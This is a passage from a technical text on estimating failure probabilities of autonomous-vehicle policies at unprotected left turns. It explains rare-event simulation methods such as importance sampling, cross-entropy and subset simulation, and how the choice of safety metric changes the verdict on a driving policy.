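Once a performance function g has a threshold, an engineer can estimate the failure probability, which is how often g falls below zero in the traffic the AV meets. The same policy can have different failure probabilities in two cities or under two definitions of g.

### A failure probability for the left turn

The worked example gave each vehicle a fixed timetable. In real traffic, the oncoming driver speeds up or slows down a little, and the AV does not always pull away equally fast. For an AV that crosses first, let

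g = oncoming car's arrival time − AV's clearing time − threshold.

Without the threshold, this is the post-encroachment time (PET), with negative values allowed. Suppose the arrival time has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 s, and the clearing time has an independent normal error of 0.3 s. The margin between them is then also normal, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58 s, and

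P(failure) = Φ(−(mean margin − threshold) / 0.58),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Mean margin | Threshold | Standard deviations from failure | Failure probability | Plain simulations for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 0 s | 1.71 | 4.3% | 2,200 |
| 3.0 s | 0 s | 5.14 | 1.3 in 10 million | 750 million |
| 3.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.57 | 0.5% | 20,000 |

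The first row is Policy A, with its gap of 5.0 s. The second row is the same AV with a gap of 7.0 s. The third row describes the same driving as the second, but its failure probability is almost 40,000 times higher because failure now means a margin below 1.5 s.

A policy's average margin is a poor predictor of its failure probability. If the AV keeps a mean margin of 3.0 s in 99 turns out of 100 and 1.0 s in the other one, the average falls only to 2.98 s. But the failure probability rises to 0.01 × 4.3% = 0.043%, more than 3,000 times the figure for an AV that always keeps 3.0 s. An engineer therefore has to simulate the whole range of gaps that the AV accepts, in the proportions in which it accepts them.

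### Plain simulation

The formula works only because the example is simple. With a real driving policy, nobody can write down the distribution of g, so engineers estimate the failure probability by simulation. In the basic method, Monte Carlo, they draw traffic at random from the assumed distribution, run the policy in it, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs.

For a true failure probability p, the number of runs needed for a relative error ε is

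N = (1 − p) / (p ε²).

With ε = 10%, this means running the simulation until about 100 failures have occurred, which explains the last column of the table. The 10% here is one standard error. Being 95% sure that the error is below 10% takes about 3.8 (1.96²) times as many runs. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, give a formula for the 95% case that doesn't square the 1.96, so it gives only about half the required number of runs.

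The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built runs at most 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, one processor would take about eight years to simulate 750 million turns of 10 s each. Stopping early does not help much. After a million runs without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 3 in a million, which is more than 20 times the true value in the second row.

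### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. It has four steps:

1. Choose a new traffic distribution q in which failures happen often.
2. Draw traffic from q and let the policy drive.
3. Give each failed run a weight, which is the probability density of its traffic under the original distribution divided by its density under q. Successful runs count as zero.
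4. Average the results over all runs.

In the second row of the table, the margin has a mean of 3.0 s. Suppose the simulation instead draws the margin from a bell curve of the same width centred on zero, so that half of the runs fail. A run with a margin of −0.1 s is about 1.4 million times more likely under this distribution than in real traffic, so it counts as 0.00000074 of a failure. Averaging these weights over all runs still gives a failure probability of 1.3 in 10 million, but a 10% relative error now requires about 600 runs instead of 750 million.

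The ideal q contains only failures, in their original proportions. A single run would then give the exact failure probability, but constructing this q requires already knowing that probability. Any other q gives a correct result on average if every failure that can happen in the original traffic can also happen under q, a condition Sarkar and Czarnecki state formally.

In practice, "can happen" is too weak a condition. Suppose that in one turn in a million a pedestrian steps into the AV's exit lane, the AV stops in the conflict zone and the oncoming car hits it. If q changes only the oncoming car's timing, 600 runs will almost certainly include no such pedestrian. The estimate will stay near 1.3 in 10 million, although the true probability is about eight times higher, and the calculated error will still be about 10%.

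Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that this can happen in a simple case where failures lie in both tails of a bell curve and q covers only one. The estimate then settles on the probability of that tail alone, and the scatter in the results gives no useful warning. The proof also covers cases in which the missed tail is the more likely one.

Importance sampling uses only the sign of g, since a run either fails or does not. But choosing q requires knowing where the failures are. The next two methods use the size of g to look for them.

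### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method learns q in rounds:

1. Start with the original traffic and simulate a batch of runs.
2. Select the worst runs by g, for example the lowest 10%.
3. Weight them as in importance sampling, and fit a new traffic distribution to them.
4. Repeat with the new distribution until enough of the runs fail.
5. Simulate a fresh batch from the final distribution and estimate the failure probability by importance sampling.

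The name comes from the fitting step, which minimises a measure of the difference between the fitted distribution and the ideal one.

With a mean margin of 3.0 s, the lowest 10% of margins average about 2.0 s, so the second batch is centred on that value. If the curve's width stays fixed and sampling noise is ignored, the centre then moves to 1.1 s, 0.2 s and −0.1 s. Four rounds of 1,000 runs and a final batch of 600 are enough, although the first batch would almost certainly contain no failures.

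This works only if g is graded. If g were just "pass" or "fail", every run in the first batch would tie and there would be no worst 10% to select. Runs also tie where g is flat, or where the time to collision (TTC) is infinite, as with Policy B.

A graded g can also lead the search in the wrong direction. In the T-junction calculation by Sadeghi and colleagues, failures occur only when the other car is beyond the range of the AV's sensors. Nearer cars leave smaller margins, so a search that follows decreasing margins moves away from the failures and ends among cases in which the AV detects the car and waits.

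The fitted distribution also has to be flexible enough to cover all the failures. Arief and colleagues tested an artificial problem with two failure regions. With a single bell curve, the cross-entropy method found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though the apparent relative error was usually below 5%. A mixture of two bell curves worked well, but an engineer testing an AV does not know in advance how many curves to use.

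Their own method calculates an upper limit on the failure probability rather than the exact figure. A neural network learns a region that is certain to contain every failure, and importance sampling estimates its probability. In a car-following simulation, they estimate that checking whether the crash probability is below 1 in 100 million would take 1,000 runs and about 400 s, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

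The guarantee assumes that any case more extreme than a failure is also a failure. That is plausible in car-following, where harder braking by the car in front is always worse, but it isn't true of a left turn. With Policy A, the AV occupies the zone from 2.0 s to 4.0 s, and the oncoming car needs 0.6 s to pass through. A car that arrives at 3 s hits the AV, but one that arrives at 1 s has left the zone before the AV enters it. The simple g used here would wrongly count the second case as a failure. Such early arrivals are far too rare to matter with a 7.0 s gap, but they would matter if the simulation included much shorter gaps.

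### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches the failures through a series of milder events. If F₁ is a mild event, F₂ a worse one inside it, and so on until F is failure itself, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the last milder event).

Each factor is large enough to estimate with a modest number of runs. The steps are:

1. Simulate a batch of runs in the original traffic and find the value of g that cuts off the lowest 10%.
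2. Make small random changes to the traffic in those runs. Keep a change only if g stays below the cut-off, and accept or reject it so that the runs keep their original proportions.
3. Find the lowest 10% of the new batch, and repeat.
4. When the cut-off reaches zero, multiply the shares together.

For the mean margin of 3.0 s, the cut-offs are 2.25, 1.64, 1.20, 0.83, 0.51 and 0.23 s. About 13% of the runs below the last cut-off are failures, so the failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.13, or 1.3 in 10 million. Reaching a relative error of 10% would take at least 40,000 runs, and more in practice, because runs generated from the same parent run resemble one another. The method is therefore less efficient here than cross-entropy, but it does not require the engineer to choose a shape for the new distribution.

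Subset simulation relies even more on the shape of g. In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed a system that fails when one input reaches 5 standard deviations from its mean or a second input reaches 4. The second input causes nearly all failures, and the true failure probability is about 3.2 in 100,000. With an ordinary g, subset simulation estimated this probability correctly.

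Breitung then replaced the part of g for the second kind of failure with a curve that is almost flat in the safe region and drops steeply near failure. Exactly the same cases failed as before, but the search now followed the steadier slope towards the rarer failures, and the estimate fell to 2.9 in 10 million, more than 100 times too low. Although the true failure probability depends only on the sign of g, an estimate of it can depend heavily on g's values in successful runs.

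In another of Breitung's tests, four equally likely failure regions surrounded the starting point, and only 9 of 50 attempts found all four. Larger batches would help, but the output doesn't show when a region has been missed. Arief and colleagues found that a closely related method, adaptive multilevel splitting, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low in their two-region problem.

An engineer can catch some of these errors by repeating the search from different starting points and with a differently shaped g. If two functions that define the same failures give different probabilities, at least one search has gone wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the searches are correct, since both may have missed the same region.

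### From lane changes to a complete driving system

Zhao and colleagues brought cross-entropy methods to AV testing with simple simulations of lane changes and car-following. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues extended the methods to a complete driving system, including a neural network that steered from camera images. They measured safety by the lowest TTC in a run.

The simulation reproduced about 2 km of the I-80 motorway in California, with the AV and five other vehicles. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five. The search could change the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers inside the network that controlled the other drivers' behaviour. It learned to box in the AV and to make the vehicles behind the AV about 20% faster.

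The next table gives some of the estimates, in dangerous runs per million, with their standard errors. One policy used lidar and the other used a camera for steering.

| Policy and TTC threshold | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar, 0.14 s | 12 ± 3 (1.3 million runs) | 20 ± 9 (100,000 runs) |
| Lidar, 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 (1.3 million runs) | 1,080 ± 95 (100,000 runs) |
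| Camera, 0.22 s | 113 ± 46 (50,000 runs) | 59 ± 18 (50,000 runs) |
| Camera, 0.24 s | 432 ± 90 (50,000 runs) | 190 ± 31 (50,000 runs) |

The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain simulation, which is useful for finding faults. The gain in precision is less clear, particularly for the lidar policy, where learning the new distribution took another 500,000 runs that the table leaves out. Plain simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the 0.14 s threshold, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The gain is more convincing for the camera policy, which needed only 20,000 runs for learning.

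The cross-entropy estimates were also lower than the best plain ones in seven of the eight comparisons that O'Kelly and colleagues report. The comparisons share runs, so they are not independent, and chance may explain part of the pattern. But a missed failure region would also make the estimates too low.

The choice of g affected which dangers the search found. The study measured TTC from the centre of the AV to the edge of the other vehicle, so TTC was above zero at the moment of a crash. Because a car's side is closer to its centre than its front is, sideswipes gave the lowest values, and the search produced many sideswipes. The study's videos include a crash and a near miss with the same lowest TTC, 0.23 s. No single threshold therefore separates the crashes from the other runs, and the estimated probability is that of a low TTC rather than a crash.

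### Junctions and roundabouts

In *Importance Sampling-Guided Meta-Training for Intelligent Agents in Highly Interactive Environments*, Arief, Timmerman and colleagues (2024) used the cross-entropy method to choose the traffic for both training and testing a policy at T-junctions and roundabouts. They described how aggressive the other drivers were with a single number and estimated its real distribution from recordings of German junctions and roundabouts.

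The performance function g was the policy's total reward. Each round of the search moved towards the level of aggressiveness that produced the lowest 10% of rewards. The policy then trained on a mixture of the levels found so far, weighted to correct for how rare each level is in real traffic. The table compares the results with those of other training methods.

| Traffic used in training | T-junction: collisions | T-junction: timeouts | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: timeouts |
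|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels of aggressiveness equally | 23% | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| The same, with weights | 13% | 2% | 18% | 7% |
| As in the recordings | 8% | 10% | 3% | 16% |
| Cross-entropy, first round | 11% | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Cross-entropy, third round | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% |

At T-junctions, three rounds gave the lowest collision rate and few timeouts. At roundabouts, the policy trained on ordinary recorded traffic had fewer collisions, but it ran out of time twice as often. Which of these two policies has the lower failure probability depends on whether a timeout counts as a failure.

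These results are better evidence for the training method than for the estimation method. At a collision rate of 3%, about 3,200 plain simulations estimate the rate with a 10% relative error, so an engineer hardly needs importance sampling. The search also adjusted only one variable, compared with hundreds in the motorway study, and Arief and colleagues expect the amount of computation to grow quickly with the number of variables.

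Some of the failures were unavoidable, for example when another car suddenly accelerated into the AV. The training procedure drops cases that the policy cannot learn to handle, but a failure probability should still include them because the AV's passengers will face them.

### Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test

The most complete recent application is the Driving Intelligence Test from the University of Michigan, which Liu and colleagues published in October 2026 alongside the separate test of individual manoeuvres. It uses the simplest possible performance function, in which a run fails if the AV crashes. The test finds dangerous cases by calculating which other vehicle is most threatening, so it does not need a graded g.

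At each moment, the software lists what every nearby vehicle might do next. For each action, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would take it by the probability of a crash with the AV if they did. It adds these products for each vehicle, and the vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger. The software makes the challenger's dangerous actions more frequent and leaves all other vehicles to drive normally.

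Every such change affects the weight of the run. Suppose a driver would normally pull out in front of the AV at a given moment with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the test raises this to 1 in 10. If the driver pulls out, the software multiplies the run's weight by 0.001. If not, it multiplies the weight by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11. A crash in a run with two such changes, where the driver pulls out both times, counts as a millionth of a crash.

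To calculate how likely a crash would be, the software substitutes a model of a human driver for the black-box AV. This is efficient if the AV has trouble in the same situations as people. If the AV fails where a person would have no difficulty, the test finds those failures only about as often as they occur in ordinary traffic.

Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe in a simulation of the Mcity track. Each run was a lap with signalised junctions, roundabouts and one unprotected left turn, and ended early if the AV crashed. After about 3,500 laps and 936 hours of computing, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have 3.00 crashes per million miles, so the AV's rate was about 1,000 times higher.

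Plain simulation could also measure this rate, since 100 crashes would take only about 33,000 simulated miles, compared with 33 million at the human rate. Importance sampling will therefore matter much more for an AV that drives nearly as well as people do.

The figure covers the whole lap, so it is not a failure probability for the left turn. But one of the faults the test revealed does concern left turns. The AV began to turn on a green light, then stopped in the junction and blocked traffic. Its prediction software ignored traffic signals, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red light. A function that counts only crashes gives that run the highest score unless another road user hits the stationary AV.

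The test also bypassed perception. The simulator told the driving software exactly where every other road user was, so none of the 3.01 crashes was caused by the sensors missing a car. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes both perception and response failures in its model of accidents at junctions, where the AV may overlook a hazard, notice it late, or respond badly to one it has seen.

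The omission matters more as the driving policy improves. With perfect perception, the AV with the 3.0 s mean margin has a failure probability of 1.3 in 10 million. If its sensors miss an oncoming car in one turn in 100,000, and half of those turns end in a collision, the failure probability rises to about 5 in a million. This is nearly 40 times higher, and almost all of it comes from perception errors.

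### What the traffic model has to get right

Every estimate in this section applies to simulated traffic. Importance sampling can estimate the simulation's failure probability very precisely, but any error in the original traffic distribution remains in the estimate.

Rare behaviour is the hardest part to model. Suppose that one oncoming driver in 1,000 is erratic, with an arrival time whose standard deviation is 2 s instead of 0.5 s. With a mean margin of 3.0 s, the probability of a margin below 1.5 s rises only from 0.50% to 0.53%, but the probability of a margin below zero rises about 500-fold, to 7 in 100,000. A traffic model can therefore closely match the observed number of near misses and still give a badly wrong crash probability.

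Errors that occur together have a similar effect. The example assumed that the car's arrival and the AV's clearing time vary independently. If the AV tends to be slow when the car is early, with a correlation of −0.5, the standard deviation of the margin rises from 0.58 s to 0.70 s, and the failure probability rises from 1.3 in 10 million to about 9 in a million.

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few examples of such behaviour. Sarkar and Czarnecki therefore model drivers as imperfect decision-makers who give different weight to distance, TTC and progress. By varying the weights, they can generate a driver who cuts in fast and close. The weights also show which kind of driver causes the failures, but data are still needed to estimate how often such drivers occur.

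Liu and colleagues build human error into the simulated traffic. At each moment, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the error rates until the mix of crash types matches real records. After this adjustment, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. This is a good sign, but the match in crash types is partly a result of the adjustment. A stronger test would be to predict crashes at junctions whose records were not used in the adjustment.

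The simulated drivers also have to react realistically to the AV. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that recordings of human traffic do not show how people behave around AVs. If simulated oncoming drivers slow down for a turning AV as they would for a human, but real drivers do not, the simulated arrival times will be too late and the estimated failure probability too low. Adding runs will not correct this error. The engineer needs recordings of real drivers meeting the AV at real junctions.

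## How the choice of metric changes the verdict on a driving policy

Policies A and B drive the same car through the same traffic without colliding with anything. The table lists the results computed for them so far and adds the time each takes to clear the conflict zone.

| Measure | Policy A (crosses ahead) | Policy B (crosses behind) | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | none | none | tie |
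| Minimum distance | 4.3 m | 3.6 m | A |
| Lowest time to collision (TTC) | 3.5 s | infinite | B |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | 1.0 s | 1.4 s | B |
| Braking that the oncoming driver needed | none | none | tie |
| Braking needed if the AV stalls 1 s after entering the zone | 7.5 m/s² | none | B |
| Time spent inside the safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) | nearly 2 s | none | B |
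| Collision probability with the plan fixed at time zero | 3% | 13% | A |
| Time to clear the zone | 4.0 s | 9.0 s | A |

Policy B does better on TTC, PET, the stall case and RSS because it lets the oncoming car go first. Since these rows all reflect the same behaviour, counting rows would not settle which policy is better. The 13% collision probability applies only to a plan that the AV cannot revise.

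The failure threshold can change the verdict even when the measure stays the same. With a PET limit of 0.5 s, both policies pass, and Policy A is better because it is 5 s quicker. With a limit of 1.2 s, only Policy B passes. Both fail with a limit of 1.50 s, the typical hurried driver's limit in the airfield experiment by Bärgman and colleagues.

A weighted sum of PET and delay also has a weight at which the ranking changes. Policy B has 0.4 s more PET than Policy A but takes 5 s longer, so Policy A scores higher if one second of delay counts for more than 0.08 s of PET.

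### The Mcity left-turn test

Liu and colleagues provide enough detail to repeat this exercise with a complete driving system. They tested Autoware.Universe in a simulation of the Mcity track, on 91 left-turn cases that they ran three times each. For every case, they calculated the gentlest braking and the gentlest acceleration that would each avoid a collision. Both calculations start from the AV's usual turning speed of 3.61 m/s, and together they determine the risk level.

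| Risk level | Braking needed | Acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.33 m/s² | up to 0.38 m/s² |
| Low | 0.33 to 2.37 m/s² | 0.38 to 1.96 m/s² |
| Medium | 2.37 to 4.18 m/s² | 1.96 to 2.73 m/s² |
| High | 4.18 to 7.06 m/s² | 2.73 to 2.87 m/s² |
| Infeasible | above 7.06 m/s² | above 2.87 m/s² |

Most of these limits come from recorded human driving. Roughly 10% of human braking is harder than the threshold for the medium level, and 1% is harder than the threshold for the high level. The limit of 7.06 m/s² reflects tyre grip on a dry road. The test leaves out trivial and infeasible cases and samples high-risk cases most densely, so its failure rates do not apply to ordinary traffic.

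Autoware failed the left-turn test because seven of the 273 runs ended in a collision. Those runs came from five cases, so the failure rate is 2.6% by run and 5.5% by case. Each case was run three times, and none ended in a collision every time. In all seven collisions, the AV braked from the start at an average of 1.85 to 2.68 m/s², but it needed 2.1 to 9.4 m/s² to stop clear of the other car.

A pass or fail result doesn't show how often a driving policy collided or came too close to another car. Autoware failed a test in which it drives straight on and another car turns left in front of it, colliding in 55.6% of runs. It passed a test in which a car in the next lane drifts into its path, although 51% of those runs came close enough to count as aggressive.

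### Five classes of behaviour

Runs without a collision fall into five classes, from aggressive to ultra-conservative. One of the measures is TTC, which Liu and colleagues normalise because some cases leave the AV much less time than others:

normalised TTC = (ln T₀ − ln TTC_min) / (ln T₀ − ln T₁.₅).

Here TTC_min is the lowest TTC in the run. T₀ is what the lowest TTC would have been if the AV had braked at once, aiming to keep 4 m of clearance. T₁.₅ is the same quantity for an AV that waits 1.5 s before braking, as a surprised human driver might. Higher scores mean a smaller margin, with 0 matching an instant reaction and 1 matching the 1.5 s delay.

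Suppose T₀ is 2.0 s and T₁.₅ is 1.0 s in one case. A lowest TTC of 1.4 s then scores 0.51, which is normal. If the reference values are 4.0 s and 2.0 s in another case, the same 1.4 s scores 1.51, which is aggressive. The normalised score therefore measures how well the AV used the time it had, and two runs with the same score can differ greatly in how close they came to a crash.

Another measure is clearance, the smallest distance between the AV and the conflict zone while the other car is in the zone. The table gives the limits for each class and, in brackets, how many of the 266 collision-free runs fell into it.

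| Class | Normalised TTC | Clearance | PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.5 or more (9) | below 0.5 m (13) | below 1.0 s (18) |
| Assertive | 1 to 1.5 (4) | 0.5 to 3 m (19) | 1.0 to 1.5 s (1) |
| Normal | 0 to 1 (3) | 3 to 8 m (87) | 1.5 to 2.0 s (0) |
| Conservative | −0.5 to 0 (5) | 8 to 15 m (118) | 2.0 to 5.0 s (26) |
| Ultra-conservative | below −0.5 (245) | 15 m or more (29) | 5.0 s or more (221) |

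By TTC, 92% of these runs were ultra-conservative. But a run's overall class in this test is its class on its worst measure, so a run is ultra-conservative overall only if it is ultra-conservative on every measure. Only 29 runs were ultra-conservative by clearance, so at most 11% can be ultra-conservative overall.

A fourth measure, the oncoming car's distance from the zone while the AV is inside, was ultra-conservative in 248 runs.

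The limits also favour policies that wait. If the AV has already crossed when the other car enters the zone, its clearance is negative, so the run counts as aggressive. Policy A would count as aggressive even if the oncoming car were a minute away. Policy B would be assertive at best, because its PET is 1.4 s. Liu and colleagues do not seem to apply the definition consistently. In their right-turn test, the AV crossed first in some runs, yet no collision-free run counted as aggressive by clearance.

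### Several failure rates from the same 273 runs

The test counts only collisions as failures. A stricter performance function could also count aggressive runs as failures, or assertive ones, or runs so cautious that they hold up traffic. The next table shows the number of failures under three such definitions, each of which includes the seven collisions.

| Measure | Aggressive runs fail | Aggressive and assertive runs fail | Aggressive and ultra-conservative runs fail |
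|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 (5.9%) | 20 (7.3%) | 261 (95.6%) |
| Clearance | 20 (7.3%) | 39 (14.3%) | 49 (17.9%) |
| PET | 25 (9.2%) | 26 (9.5%) | 246 (90.1%) |

Which measure is strictest depends on what counts as a failure. PET produces the most failures if only aggressive runs fail, clearance if assertive runs fail too, and TTC if excessive caution counts as a fault. Under TTC alone, the same driving can have a failure rate of 5.9% or 95.6%, depending on whether the engineer counts excessive caution as a fault.

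The measures also classify individual runs differently. Four runs were classed as aggressive or assertive by TTC even though nobody was close to a collision. Their PET was 5.0 to 7.7 s, and the AV stayed 4.7 to 5.9 m from the zone. The initial TTC in these runs was 5.2 to 9.1 s, and the AV began to brake only 0.7 to 1.0 s after the start. The normalisation probably explains their class, because a long initial TTC makes both reference values large, so a relaxed response looks late.

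Conversely, at least nine runs were aggressive by PET but not by TTC. These deserve more attention, because PET was 0.5 s or less in every run classed as aggressive by that metric. In 13 of those PET-aggressive runs, PET was exactly zero, although the vehicles did not touch.

For this policy, any PET limit from 1.5 s to 4.2 s gives the same 26 failures. No run without a collision had a PET between 1.4 s and 4.2 s, because the AV either let the other car go with plenty of time to spare or only just avoided it. Raising the limit to 5 s doubles the failures to 52, or 19%, by adding slow turns that were only slightly faster than the rest.

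These counts come from the paper's appendix and differ from its summary table. The summary lists no aggressive runs after the other car has passed, whereas the appendix lists 18 by PET. For the earlier part of the turn, the summary classes 66% of runs as ultra-conservative. Under the worst-measure rule, at most 29 of the 266 runs can be in that class, because only 29 are ultra-conservative by clearance. The appendix is the better source because its classes add up to 266 runs for each measure and it describes individual runs.

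### How far car-following metrics disagree

The Mcity results cover one driving system. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023), an NHTSA-funded study, compared many more metrics in a simpler situation, one vehicle following another on a straight road. It covers 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022. Counting different settings of the same metric separately gives 51 versions, including versions of TTC, required deceleration, RSS and jerk.

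Metres cannot be compared directly with seconds or with a yes-or-no result. But every metric has a better and a worse direction, so the researchers could convert each output into a category and check how often two metrics gave the same one. Their agreement index runs from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They applied it to normal motorway driving and to a set of collisions and near misses.

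The average agreement between pairs of metrics was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262. Some pairs therefore agreed almost completely, while others agreed less than half the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that no dominant consensus exists. This undermines the common practice of justifying a new metric by showing that its results match expectations on some examples. The accepted metrics disagree so much that people proposing a new one can probably find some results to support it.

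Some of the disagreement is harmless. Jerk measures smoothness, so it need not rank vehicles in the same order as TTC. The average also does not show which metric is right when two differ. Even so, car-following should be the easy case, because both vehicles move in the same direction and every metric in the study applies. A left turn adds choices about the conflict zone, the predicted path and who goes first, and each choice can make the metrics differ more.

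### Planner rankings

Benchmark designers also choose between open-loop and closed-loop scoring. An open-loop score compares the policy's plan with what a human driver did in a recording, without letting the policy drive. A closed-loop score measures how the policy drives in simulation.

In the worked example, open-loop and closed-loop evaluation rank two policies in opposite order. Suppose the human in the recording turned exactly as Policy A does. After 4 s, a policy that starts one second late is 4.5 m behind the human, and a policy that waits at the yield point is 13 m behind. The late start therefore gets the better open-loop score if the score is based on distance from the human. In closed loop, however, the late AV leaves the conflict zone at 5.0 s, just as the oncoming car arrives, while the waiting AV is safe.

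Dauner and colleagues reported this kind of reversal on the nuPlan benchmark in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). A simple rule-based planner did best in closed loop, while learned models that predicted the human's path more accurately drove worse. The gap that *LaWanle* found in 2026 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop turns also suggests that the verdict depends on the metric.

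Closed-loop results still depend on what the benchmark measures. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* compares five planners on unprotected left turns in the nuPlan simulator, with 20 runs each. The planners share a prediction network but use its output differently.

| Planner | Collisions | Deadlocks | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
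| Proposed planner | 0% | 5% | 2.62 m/s |
| Predicts others without regard to its own plan | 5% | 15% | 2.60 m/s |
| Predicts reactions to its previous plan only | 5% | 10% | 2.34 m/s |
| Considers one future per car | 10% | 20% | 2.51 m/s |
| Keeps the probabilities of the futures fixed | 10% | 30% | 2.32 m/s |

The proposed planner ranks first in every column, but the order of the others varies by column. The planner that predicts reactions to its previous plan ranks second on deadlocks and fourth on speed. The planner that considers one future per car is faster but collides twice as often.

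These differences are small in absolute terms. Collision counts range from zero to two, and even the widest gap, between one deadlock and six, could be due to chance.

The ranking of the planners also depends on the manoeuvre. When the same planners merged from a motorway on-ramp, the one that predicts reactions to its previous plan had the highest collision rate, at 25%, though it had tied for second place on the left turn. Averaging over both manoeuvres would hide this change.

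### Collisions against timeouts in learned policies

A learned policy can reduce its collision rate by driving better or by turning less often. Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) studied this trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, where an autonomous vehicle had to turn left at a junction without signals while avoiding a car, a pedestrian or both.

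The researchers first trained policies by ordinary reinforcement learning, with 1 point for finishing the turn and a penalty for a collision. When they set the penalty at 5 points, the AV stayed where it was. For their second method, they calculated before training the best achievable probability of finishing without a collision after each possible action, and they let the policy choose only actions for which this probability exceeded 99.99%. The policy then only had to learn to finish the turn quickly.

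The next table gives the results of 10,000 simulations per policy. The first row is for a policy that picks randomly from the permitted actions.

| Policy | Collisions, one car | Time steps, one car | Collisions, car and pedestrian | Time steps, car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random permitted actions | 0% | 76.3 | 0% | 87.3 |
| Rule-based | 2.18% | 26.6 | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Ordinary learning | 0.2% | 14.8 | 0.96% | 22.2 |
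| Constrained learning | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 28.5 |

Random driving ties for first place if only collisions count, although it takes more than three times as long as constrained learning. Ordinary learning ranks first on time alone. With one car, it saves about 7.6 time steps per turn but has a collision in one turn out of 500. When both time and collisions count, it therefore ranks first only if a collision is treated as equivalent to less than about 3,800 time steps of delay, which hardly anyone would accept.

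A safer policy can also be quicker. When the AV had to avoid only a pedestrian, the constrained policy had no collisions and took 17.2 steps, while the ordinary policy collided in 0.63% of runs and took 22.7 steps. But 10,000 runs without a collision do not confirm that the constrained policy met the 99.99% target, because they are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, and the target allows only 1 in 10,000.

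*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in October 2025, shows how misleading a collision rate can be when policies start to fail. It tests left-turn policies while a program trained as an adversary makes small changes to their inputs. The table gives results for a maximum change of 0.03 in each input. PPO, SAC and TD3 are general-purpose learning algorithms, FNI is a method designed for safety, and IGCARL is the study's own method.

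| Policy | Completed turns | Collisions | Neither | Collisions per completed turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGCARL | 74.5% | 25.5% | 0% | 0.3 |
| TD3 | 3.4% | 45.3% | 51.4% | 13.4 |
| FNI | 50.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 1.0 |
| SAC | 35.4% | 64.6% | 0% | 1.8 |
| PPO | 3.5% | 96.5% | 0% | 27.6 |

TD3 has the second-lowest collision rate but also the lowest completion rate. About half of its runs ended in neither a collision nor a completed turn, presumably because time ran out. Its average speed was 8.2 m/s, compared with more than 12 m/s for the others. TD3 is no better than PPO when judged by completed turns, even though PPO crashed nearly every time.

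Dividing collisions by completed turns ranks the policies more sensibly, because a policy can no longer improve its score by stopping. With this measure, FNI moves well ahead of TD3. However, the measure is undefined for a policy that never completes a turn. The same choice of metric arises in Arief and colleagues' roundabout results, where the policy with the fewest collisions had the most timeouts.

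### Training a policy on the metric that judges it

A policy trained to score well on a metric will usually do so, which makes that metric weaker evidence of safety. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, trained two policies to turn at a junction without signals and then evaluated each policy on both objectives. One learned to keep the greatest possible distance from other cars, and the other learned to make other drivers brake as little as possible. A prediction module blocked any action predicted to cause a collision, and no collisions occurred in training.

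Over 1,000 test runs, each policy did best on its own objective. Isele and colleagues explain the difference with the example of an automated vehicle crossing through a gap between two cars. To maximise distance, it should cross in the middle of the gap. To minimise braking, it should cross right behind the first car, leaving the second car as much room as possible.

The AV from the worked example occupies the conflict zone for 2 s. Suppose the second car arrives 8 s after the first has left the zone. Crossing in the middle of that gap leaves 3 s on each side. Entering 0.5 s after the first car leaves 5.5 s before the second, so nobody has to brake, but the smaller PET is only 0.5 s. Under the Mcity limits, that run would be classed as aggressive. A policy trained on braking could therefore meet its training objective and still fail a PET test.

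Training on distance also produced more timeouts. The policy received 0.1 × (d − 10) points for a completed turn, where d is the smallest distance to another car in metres, up to 50 m. Suppose the AV can turn now with a distance of 15 m, for 0.5 points, or wait for an even chance of a 50 m turn or a timeout. With a timeout penalty of 1 point, waiting averages 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 points, so the AV waits. With a penalty of 10 points, waiting averages −3 points, so it turns. Isele and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 5 and 10 points and found that the penalty changed the number of timeouts, but large penalties could disrupt learning.

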